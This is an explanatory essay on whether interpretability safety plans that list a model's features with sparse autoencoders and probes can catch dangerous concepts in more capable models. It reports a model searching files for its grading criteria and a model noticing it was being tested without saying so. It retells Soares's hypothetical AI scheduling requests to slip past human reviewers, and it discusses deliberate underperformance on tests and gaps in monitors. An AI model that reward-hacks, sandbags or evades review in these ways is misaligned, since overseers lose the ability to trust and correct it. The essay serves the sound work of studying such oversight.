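# Whether safety plans based on listing a model's concepts survive new concepts in more capable models

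## What are a model's concepts, and how do researchers list them?

Some AI safety plans depend on finding particular concepts inside a model, such as deception or a goal, and then checking, monitoring or editing them. These plans need a list of the concepts the model uses, which researchers normally compile by studying a single model. More capable models may use concepts that aren't on the list. Some people argue that this defeats the plans, while others reply that researchers would only have to make a new list.

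The 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview shows how the problem could arise. Anthropic's researchers took a snapshot of the model during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and trained a small network to split the snapshot's internal state into a long list of components, each of which seemed to stand for one concept. They picked out the components that matched a prepared list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). Then they sampled transcripts from post-training at intervals and flagged those on which such a component was unusually active, at the 99th percentile of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, a component labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system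 for the criteria that would decide its score.

Suppose the company now trains a stronger successor and checks it with the same list, and none of the worrying components becomes active. The check would give this result if the successor were harmless, but also if it manipulated people using a concept that isn't on the list. In practice, researchers usually make a new list for every model, as *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) points out. But they can easily reuse the set of worrying concepts they look for, which comes from people whose experience is with earlier models.

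### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, it holds a list of numbers called the activation. Looking for concepts by checking which texts make each number large works badly, because the same number can be large for unrelated kinds of text. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, the unit behind one such number, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

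Researchers therefore look at combinations of numbers. An activation with m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions, and a combination of the numbers is a direction in that space. A feature is a pattern in activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one concept. If there is a direction for French, the activation for a French text has a large value along it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite a well-known observation as support for treating concepts as directions. Subtracting a model's numbers for "man" from its numbers for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to its numbers for "queen".

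They also admit that "feature" is hard to define, and they consider three working definitions without committing to any. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features. Some concepts may not be single directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses evidence that some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes up two dimensions, although researchers still dispute how to interpret that result.

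A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, and a model that has learned from a large part of the internet presumably needs far more concepts than that. It can store them by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is superposition, and a case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. Let the features be "the text is in French", "the text is a contract" and "the text is about golf", and set their directions 120 degrees apart:

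- French: d₁ = (1, 0)
- contract: d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- golf: d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

An ordinary French text, with the French feature at strength 2, has the activation (2, 0). To recover each feature's strength, one multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the products. This gives 2 for French and −1 for each of the others. The negative values are interference from the overlap between directions. An operation called ReLU removes them by replacing every negative number with zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. Shi and colleagues analyze the same arrangement and show that the recovery is exact at every strength as long as only one feature is active.

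The same procedure can fail when two features are active. A French contract with French at 2 and contract at 1 has the activation (1.5, 0.87), for which the procedure returns 1.5 for French and 0 for contract. A cleverer method could still recover the correct strengths, since no other pair of these features produces that point. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no method can tell those two texts apart.

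So superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts and few occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this with small artificial networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them, despite the interference between them. The researchers said they did not know how much of this would carry over to real networks.

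### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they could not find all three in the example. Most researchers have instead used the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a dictionary, a large learned list of directions.

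To make one, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at a chosen layer. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion of them, each with 512 numbers. The SAE turns each activation x into a list of strengths f, with one strength for every entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row per entry, and b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets. This half of the SAE is the encoder. Because of the ReLU, an entry is either off, at zero, or on at some positive strength. The other half, the decoder, adds up the directions dᵢ of the active entries, each multiplied by its strength:

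x ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b_dec

Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions so as to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and the first term measures how far it is from the original. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. Researchers choose λ to set how much the penalty counts. All directions must have length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long, without making the entries any sparser. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and prevented this problem by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

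The penalty steers the SAE towards the right directions, as the plane with three features shows. One dictionary might contain the three true directions, and another might contain four entries that point left, right, up and down. Both can perfectly rebuild the activation of any text that has a single feature, so the first term of the loss is the same for both. For a contract at strength 2, whose activation is (−1, 1.73), the dictionary of true directions needs only one entry, at strength 2. The other needs "left" at 1 and "up" at 1.73, for a total of 2.73, so its penalty is higher.

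The penalty favors lower strengths even when the right entries are active, so the SAE tends to understate those strengths. Many later designs, which Shi and colleagues review, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest entries for each activation.

Bricken and colleagues built dictionaries with up to 131,072 entries for activations of 512 numbers. Templeton and colleagues went up to about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Researchers choose a dictionary's size, but nobody knows how many features the model has, so the dictionary is only an estimate of those features. A dictionary with far more entries than the activation has dimensions does not prove that the model stores that many concepts.

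### Labels are guesses

Training produces a dictionary of numbered directions without names. To name an entry, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues named entry 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary after the Golden Gate Bridge because it responded most strongly to passages that mention the bridge. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the label fitted the texts that activated the entry. For dictionaries with millions of entries, language models write the labels too. A common test of a label is whether a person or a model can use it to predict where the entry will be active.

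A label is a guess about a feature, made by a person or by a machine in human words. People can easily make such guesses even when there is no concept to find. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators read the sentences that scored highest on particular numbers in the activation and found a common pattern in 80 percent of the sets. The annotators also found one in 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions, but in only 14 percent of random collections of sentences. The sentences that score highest on almost any direction seem to have something in common, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the model uses the concept. The experiment was small, with 25 numbers and 33 random directions, but annotators found patterns no more often for the numbers than for the random directions.

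*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warns that people who read the top texts may project their own concepts onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones. They would then give an unfamiliar feature the nearest familiar name, and the list would look more complete than it is.

Even an accurate label doesn't show how the model uses the concept. A feature for deception might be active because the model is deceiving someone, or because it is reading a spy novel. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Mythos Preview and had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. To learn what a feature does, researchers have to raise or lower its strength and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from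 the label.

An SAE can also produce too much output for a person to read. It handles one token position at a time, and researchers at Anthropic report that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. They have tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation to make the output readable.

### Probes, which need the concept first

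A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept chosen in advance. To build one for deception, researchers gather honest and deceptive texts, record the model's activations on both, and fit a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones. Training a probe takes much less compute than training an SAE, and probes often work well for concepts that someone can define and illustrate.

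Probing requires somebody to think of the concept and supply examples, so it can find only concepts "that we were already looking for", as Sharkey and colleagues put it. A good score shows only that the information is present in the activation, and the model may never use it. Probes can recover a wide range of properties even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A bad score is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues give the example of two rare features that share a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. A weighted sum can never account for more than half of the variation in either feature, but a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

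An SAE needs no list of concepts in advance, so it can in principle produce a feature for a concept that nobody had thought of. The results still depend on human choices. An SAE can learn only from the texts that researchers give it, and Sharkey and colleagues mention SAEs trained on general web-style text that lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. After training, people also decide which features to watch. The monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview began from a list of prespecified concepts, to which the researchers added notable features they came across in individual transcripts. An SAE's dictionary could therefore include a feature for a new concept without anyone monitoring it.

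### Ontologies and the gap between them

An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. An ontology gap is a mismatch between the concepts a model uses and those its overseers or their tools can express. Small models already provide examples. One small network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only afterward.

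The plane with three features can also show what happens when a dictionary is missing a feature. Suppose a new version of the model has a fourth feature, for poetry, in the direction (−1, 0), but researchers still use an SAE that learned only the original three. A poem at strength 2 has the activation (−2, 0). The SAE wrongly labels it as contract at 1 and golf at 1, and rebuilds the activation as (−1, 0), half its true size. The error in the rebuilt activation suggests that something is wrong, but doesn't show that the missing feature is poetry.

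Such an error can also occur without new concepts. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested published dictionaries for two of Google's Gemma models on copies of the models with some of the weights removed. When half the weights were removed from the smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, the share of variation that the dictionary failed to rebuild rose from 1.1 percent to 7.7 percent. Under a gentler rule for choosing which weights to remove, it rose to only 2.4 percent. The pruned copies presumably had shifted activations but no new concepts, so refitting the dictionary to the altered model might correct the error. With a real ontology gap, people would still have to recognise and name the new entries after refitting.

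Three safety plans depend on lists of this kind, or at least on finding the right concept inside the model. Enumerative safety means listing all of a model's features and checking that none of them is dangerous or used dangerously. Auditing for hidden objectives means systematically investigating whether a model pursues a goal it does not disclose when asked, for instance by searching its features for traces of that goal. Retargeting the search means finding a model's internal planning process, locating a goal chosen by people among the model's concepts, and pointing the process at that goal.

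## How could a list of features show that a model is safe?

Enumerative safety goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper about small networks that represent five features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought the most promising approach was to identify every feature in the model and then make claims about all of them at once. Superposition blocks this approach. Without it, each feature could have its own neuron, and researchers could list the features by listing the neurons.

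Chris Olah of Anthropic, a co-author of that paper, returned to the idea in 2023. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah's talk to other researchers, described the claim that safety work most needs, which is that the model will never deliberately do some harmful thing X in any situation it could be in. Olah's essay *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) adds that researchers might be able to support such a claim by going through a complete set of features one by one. Olah called this "vague, highly speculative" and treated it as a research direction, well beyond what anyone could do at the time.

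### What a list offers that tests cannot

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use and sees no deception. The developer can then be 95 percent confident that the model deceives people in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 such cases. At that rate, a billion conversations could still include about 300,000 deceptive ones. The bound also holds only if later inputs resemble the tested ones, and a model that behaves well only when it seems to be under test would break that assumption. Olah points out that machine learning usually deals with averages over familiar inputs, whereas the safety claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the tests.

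Researchers can't test a model on every input, but a dictionary of features has a fixed number of entries. If the dictionary is complete, the model's activation on any input is some combination of those entries. Researchers who understood every entry and every way the entries can interact would then know something about inputs they had never tested. They might also catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for, since the features involved would already be in the dictionary.

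Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that a model's deception features take no part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. In an image model that Olah studied, for example, the circuit for detecting cars responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Finding no entry for deception in the list would not be enough, because Elhage and colleagues expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. In a language model, researchers might instead hope to show that the deception features help it follow the plot of a novel but do not influence what it tells users about its own actions. They would still have to define "deliberate", and Olah admitted that it was very unclear how to do so.

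### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Everything the model computes, it computes through features.
2. The list contains all of those features.
3. Each label is correct in every context, including contexts that nobody has examined.
4. Any danger shows in a single feature, or in a combination of features that people can check.
5. The list still fits the model in use.

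If all five hold and the check finds nothing, no input can make the model do X. If any of them is false, the model may still be harmless, but the check no longer proves it.

If the model does some of its computing without features, even a perfect list of features leaves part of the model unexamined. An incomplete list may be missing the dangerous feature. Olah worried in particular about features that are active so rarely that researchers never come across them, and existing dictionaries do leave out part of what their models represent. A wrong label can make a dangerous feature look harmless. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons seem to have one meaning in the texts that activate them most strongly but respond to other things at lower strengths. If the danger lies in combinations of features that are too numerous to check, every feature on the list can pass inspection even though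 the model is dangerous. And if the developer trains the model further or replaces it with a stronger one, the check no longer covers the model in use, which may have concepts that the old list lacks.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts the premises about features and labels even for a model that never changes. Smith argues that enumerative safety assumes a strong feature hypothesis, that a model represents everything it computes with as directions in its activations and that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. Smith considers a weaker hypothesis well supported, that models represent many interesting things as directions. Finding a direction for Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge is evidence for the weaker hypothesis, but no number of such directions would show that the model computes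 with nothing else.

Some directions might have no meaning in terms of the model's input or output. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. A model could use a direction in the same way, and people who looked for a common theme in the texts that activate it would find either nothing useful or a misleading theme. Smith found a milder case in small language models. Several SAE entries clearly helped the model track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that produced the strongest activations suggested something narrower.

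A more serious problem for the plan is that a system can behave as if it had a goal without representing the goal anywhere. A bacterium acts in ways that tend to increase its number of descendants, though nothing inside it represents that aim. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this tacit representation, and gives the chess program AlphaZero as another example. AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations ranked it higher. Some value inside the program must record the choice, but the program may not represent the reason for it anywhere. If a language model deceived people in this tacit way, a complete and correctly labelled list of its features would contain no sign of the deception.

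This argument shows what could happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like AlphaZero's inside a language model, and accepts that researchers can read some judgements about a chess position directly from AlphaZero's network. Olah had also avoided part of the objection by declining to define features as concepts that people understand. Researchers studying image models at first puzzled over neurons that responded to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, but later found that these neurons helped detect the edges of objects against a blurred background. A defender of the list can therefore allow for strange features and hope that people will learn to understand them. That keeps the premise that the model computes through features, but makes it harder to be sure that every label is right.

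### Features of the activations or features of the model?

Even a model that does compute with directions may not use the directions an SAE finds. *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in the numbers, from features of the model, which the model's later layers use. An SAE has no information about what those layers do.

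In one of the essay's examples, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers use colour and shape separately, so the model's own features are blue, red, square and circle. Suppose their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1 when present. A dictionary of these four features needs two entries to rebuild the activation for a blue square, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with one entry for each kind of object can rebuild it with a single entry at strength 1.41, the diagonal of a unit square. The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it, although the model never uses "blue square" as a unit.

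A claim about all inputs has to cover combinations that were missing from the text used to train the SAE. Suppose red circles never occurred in that text, and the SAE learned entries only for red squares, blue circles and blue squares. The model can still represent a red circle by combining red with circle. To rebuild that activation, the SAE would have to add its entries for red square and blue circle and subtract the one for blue square, but the strengths in an SAE can't be negative. So the list would have no way to express a combination that the model could handle the first time it appeared.

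In another of the essay's examples, ten neurons together approximate the square of a number. Later layers use only one direction in these neurons' activations, the one that gives the answer. The other nine are by-products of the calculation. An SAE trained on the activations can't distinguish the direction that matters from the others, and it may return several that all seem related to the task and that people give plausible labels. There may also be no single correct list of features. A model might store a thousand animals as mixtures of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. A circuit that uses size looks simple when described with a list of attributes, but describing it with a list of animals takes a thousand small connections. A circuit that stores a fact about cats is simple to describe with the list of animals but takes fifty connections with the list of attributes.

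Researchers have other reasons not to treat a neat dictionary as proof that they have found the model's own units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that SAEs, like probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Changing a feature's strength is a better test, but it can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing the activation along a direction can produce the expected change in behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

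The Apollo essay suggests using more information about the model, for instance by training one dictionary on several layers together or by breaking down the weights instead of the activations. It also expresses doubt that any public technique, in its plain form, could deal with all of its examples. Some readers were less worried. They argued that if an SAE finds the right content but divides it up differently from the model, researchers may be able to work out the model's own division from what the later layers do, and that descriptions at more than one level can be useful. That seems a fair answer for someone trying to understand a particular behaviour, but it is weaker for a guarantee, because researchers would have to repeat the work for every part of the model that might matter.

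### Harmless parts and dangerous combinations

Even if the list is complete and every label is right, someone still has to check how the features combine. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an account of work at the Alignment Research Center, Winer (2026) warns against a deliberately bad plan, which is to examine a model's neurons one at a time and declare the whole model free of deception because no single neuron can be deceptive. The plan fails because deception depends on how the neurons interact, and checking features one at a time would fail for the same reason.

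A dictionary of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 1,000,000 features has about 500 billion. A computer that checked a million combinations per second would finish the pairs in under six days. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, which would take more than 5,000 years, and sets of four would take over a billion years. Real activations involve much larger sets. Anthropic's researchers reported an upper limit of roughly 300 active features for an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet, and there are about 10¹¹⁸⁵ possible sets of 300.

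Instead of checking every combination of features, researchers could check only those that occur in recorded text, since 300 active features give just 44,850 pairs. But they would then be sampling inputs again, which the list was supposed to avoid. They could also use the model's weights to rule out features that have no influence on one another. Olah put more hope in feature families, groups of similar features that differ in one or two respects, such as a particular word in a particular language. If a million features fell into 1,000 families, there would be only 499,500 pairs of families to study. This saves work only to the extent that the members of a family behave alike, and a single feature that behaves differently from the rest of its family could be dangerous.

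In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described how deception might arise from a combination of this kind. In his story, an AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it now has an internal mechanism that stops any thought resembling the start of a deceptive plan. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because people are reading the instructions, but the AI can't pursue that thought, since wondering how to avoid review would set off the mechanism.

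The AI's reasoning about the delays therefore keeps stalling. Another part of the AI detects this and tries a general technique that has worked before, which is to translate a difficult problem into an abstract network of points and connections. The AI uses the same format for strategy games and routing data. The laboratory staff become points in the network, and their tendency to check instructions carefully becomes a number on a connection. A search through the network finds that the AI should send a dozen small requests first, then send the long one on a certain day of the week. Translated back, this is a plan for slipping instructions past the reviewers. Every step was ordinary problem-solving, and the mechanism for detecting deception had never had to work on abstract networks.

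Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to reason in stranger ways, but the argument behind it is more general. If deceiving people would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at finding useful facts may find it by many routes. Developers can't simply remove the techniques involved, because the AI needs them for legitimate work.

Soares was criticising plans to train deception out of a model, but the story is also a problem for a list of features. The list could be complete and accurately labelled, with features for networks, delays, weekdays and staff habits, and none of them would look dangerous. An observer who examined the features for staff habits and scheduling together might become suspicious, but would need some reason to pick that combination out of billions. Some readers replied that an AI that wanted to be honest would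 look out for such plans and reject them, much as it looks for other mistakes. That might prevent the deception, but the AI's safety would then depend on its goals, which a list of harmless-looking features doesn't establish.

Winer concludes that researchers should break a model into pieces that are simple and cannot combine to produce a bad result. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such pieces to estimate from the weights how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without first observing one. The estimate would still be meant to cover untested inputs, but researchers would no longer inspect features one by one.

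### A useful signal is a weaker claim

Many researchers would say that this standard is too strict. To monitor a model, they think they only need a pattern in the activations that is reliably present when the model misbehaves and usually absent otherwise. Suppose 100 transcripts in a million are deceptive, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of the honest ones. Reviewers could then find most of the deception by reading about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million. This would work even if researchers had never identified most of the model's features.

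The large interpretability teams have moved in this direction. Smith's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 18 months, including monitors that read activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Researchers have already found useful signals without a full list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,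 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

A monitor of this kind doesn't need a complete list of features, and nobody has to check every combination of them. But its signal still has to mean the same thing in new situations and work on the model in use. The Apollo essay warns that features taken from activations alone might mislead even a monitor, because they may have no clear causal connection to what the model does. Britain's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

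The weaker claim is also lopsided, because finding misalignment is stronger evidence than failing to find it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and is optimistic about using it to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". For example, suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its new model is deceptive. Its monitor never raises a false alarm and detected 90 percent of deceptive models in earlier trials. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance that the new model is deceptive falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. But if this model would deceive people using concepts that the earlier models lacked, the true detection rate might be only 10 percent, and the same result would lower the chance only to about 47 percent. An alarm would be conclusive in either case. To interpret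 the absence of an alarm, the company needs to know the detection rate for the new model, which it can't learn from trials on older models.

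## How complete are feature lists for the models they were made from?

A dictionary can miss concepts that a model already uses. The best-known measurements of this are from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues built three dictionaries of different sizes for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To test whether the entries covered whole families of concepts, they gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five entries most active on the last token. Claude described what each entry responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

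One of the families was the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found entries for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, leaving about 13 of the 32 without one. They could measure this gap because people have a list of London boroughs and could ask the model about each. No such list exists for concepts that people don't have.

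### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Chemical elements that come up often in text almost always had an entry, while rarely mentioned ones usually had none. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and found roughly the same relation in all of them. A concept has about an even chance of its own entry if it occurs about once in N tokens of text, where N is the number of working entries in the dictionary. Many entries in a large dictionary are dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they don't count toward N.

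| Entries | Dead | Working entries | A concept has an even chance of an entry if it occurs about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

Consider a rare concept that matters for safety, such as an AI deliberately doing badly on a test so that its developers won't restrict it. Suppose this comes up once in 500 million tokens. That is about 40 times too rare to have an even chance of an entry in the largest dictionary. For an even chance, researchers would need about 500 million working entries, or 1.4 billion in all if 65 percent were still dead. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training text to grow in proportion to the number of entries, and compute grows with the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps.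 Training would therefore take about 1,700 times as much compute as the largest dictionary did.

Changing the text used to train the dictionary might take much less compute than training a larger dictionary. A concept that is rare in general text might occur once in 10,000 tokens in a collection of transcripts about AI systems under test, and a small dictionary could then have an entry for it. Templeton and colleagues could not check this because they trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude's own training text. They couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Claude's was the one that mattered. In any case, researchers can collect suitable transcripts only for a concept they have already thought of. The relation between a concept's frequency and whether it gets an entry was also measured on things with one-word names. Deliberate underperformance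 has no such name, so its frequency would be hard to count.

A dictionary can still express a concept that has no entry of its own by combining other entries. Without an entry for New York City, for example, it could combine "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Similarly, entries for exams, pretence and low scores might together express deliberate underperformance. But each of those entries looks harmless on its own, so somebody would have to notice the combination.

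The three dictionaries accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Researchers can gauge how much this matters by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's rebuilt version and letting the model continue from there. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts by an interpretability researcher, estimated that with the best SAEs of the time, the altered model usually predicted the next token only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original's compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion into compute is hard to do accurately. Some of the damage may also come from the SAE giving the right entries the wrong strengths, so it doesn't measure missing concepts directly. Still, DeepMind's interpretability team wrote at the end of 2025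 that the error was significant and showed no signs of going away.

### Entries spent on concepts already found

Some of the extra entries in a larger dictionary cover new concepts, while others divide existing concepts into more specific ones. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of entries about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

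Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this splitting could become seriously wasteful. They model training as dividing N entries among the features to minimize the average loss. A simple feature, which is either present or absent, needs only one entry, and a second would not lower the loss. If all features are simple, the best division gives one entry to each of the N most common features, which agrees with what Templeton and colleagues found.

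A curved feature, such as the circle for the days of the week, can use many more entries. An SAE can cover a circle with a few entries that each handle one arc, but more entries with shorter arcs can lower the loss a little further. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on an artificial circle, the gains levelled off only after dozens of entries.

Suppose a curved feature is present in 10 percent of activations, and its loss with n entries is 1/√n. Adding a 1,001st entry for it lowers the average loss by about 1.6 millionths. A first entry for a simple feature that is present once in a million activations would lower the loss by at most 1 millionth. So training favours the curved feature, and the rare feature gets no entry. In one simulation where the most common feature was curved in this way and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

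In general, how the number of features found grows with the number of dictionary entries N depends on two exponents, α and β. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature that receives n entries is proportional to n^−β. The number of features found grows in proportion to N if β is larger than α, but only in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many features.

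Michaud and colleagues don't know either number for a real model, and they leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. In some of their trials, where the distance from the centre varied as well as the position on the curve, the SAEs soon stopped splitting the feature. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are also mildly reassuring. As the number of working entries grew, at least up to 12 million, the frequency a concept needed to get an entry fell in step. That would be surprising if curved features were taking up most of the new entries.

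### Two training runs give two dictionaries

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary simply listed the model's features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed.

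The entries have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each entry in one dictionary with a different entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times and the paired directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. Only 42 percent of the entries were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries made from Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 percent.

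People could make sense of many of the other entries. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and in a test, its label predicted well where the entry would be active. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Someone with only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that it lacked the entry for country names.

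Merging the features from nine SAEs would give a much longer list than one SAE provides, but there is little sign that it would be nearly complete. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35 percent of the features in one were missing from all eight others. If each SAE had an independent 42 percent chance of finding any feature in a common pool, that figure would be only about 1 percent (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The figure was still falling slowly as the researchers added SAEs, but the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero. The features that were active least often tended to be the ones that no other SAE had found, which makes the result more worrying for rare concepts.

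These percentages depend on how researchers build the SAE. The older design with a sparsity penalty gave more overlap than the design that keeps only the k strongest entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older design and smaller dictionaries found more than 90 percent overlap. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. This makes it hard to get both high overlap and coverage of rare concepts, because a dictionary has to be large to include them.

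Two SAEs can divide up the same content differently, as in the example of the blue square, so 42 percent overlap doesn't mean that each one missed most of what the model represents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that nobody should treat its entries as an exhaustive list of the features the model uses. For enumerative safety, this is nearly as bad as missing content, because the plan depends on knowing which units to check.

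### Can researchers make dictionaries repeatable?

Using the same seed is the easiest way to get the same dictionary twice, but it doesn't make the dictionary more accurate. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection. Another team had found good agreement between SAEs from neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to it.

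In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) looked for changes that would make separate runs agree for better reasons. They proved that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still use different entries for the same activation. For example, a two-dimensional dictionary might include "right" (1, 0), "up" (0, 1) and "diagonal" (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the activation (2, 1) from "right" at 2 and "up" at 1, or from "right" at 1 and "diagonal" at 1.41. Both versions are accurate and use two entries, so limiting only the number of active entries doesn't determine which one an SAE uses. "Up" could therefore be active in one run and inactive in the next.

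The ambiguity arises because "diagonal" lies close to the other two directions. Nelson and colleagues show that the choice of entries becomes nearly unique if entries that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. Nobody could check this for every possible combination in a dictionary of realistic size, so they require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They also allow negative strengths, which lets one entry represent both a concept and its opposite, where ordinary SAEs often use two. These SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than the standard design and varied less from one run to the next.

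This is real progress on repeatability, but the guarantee holds only for activations like those in the training data. The ambiguity could return if a model started to combine concepts in new ways. A repeatable dictionary also isn't necessarily correct. SAEs can find plausible features even in networks with random weights, so two runs could produce the same readable list for a network that has learned nothing.

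### Would a list of neurons be complete?

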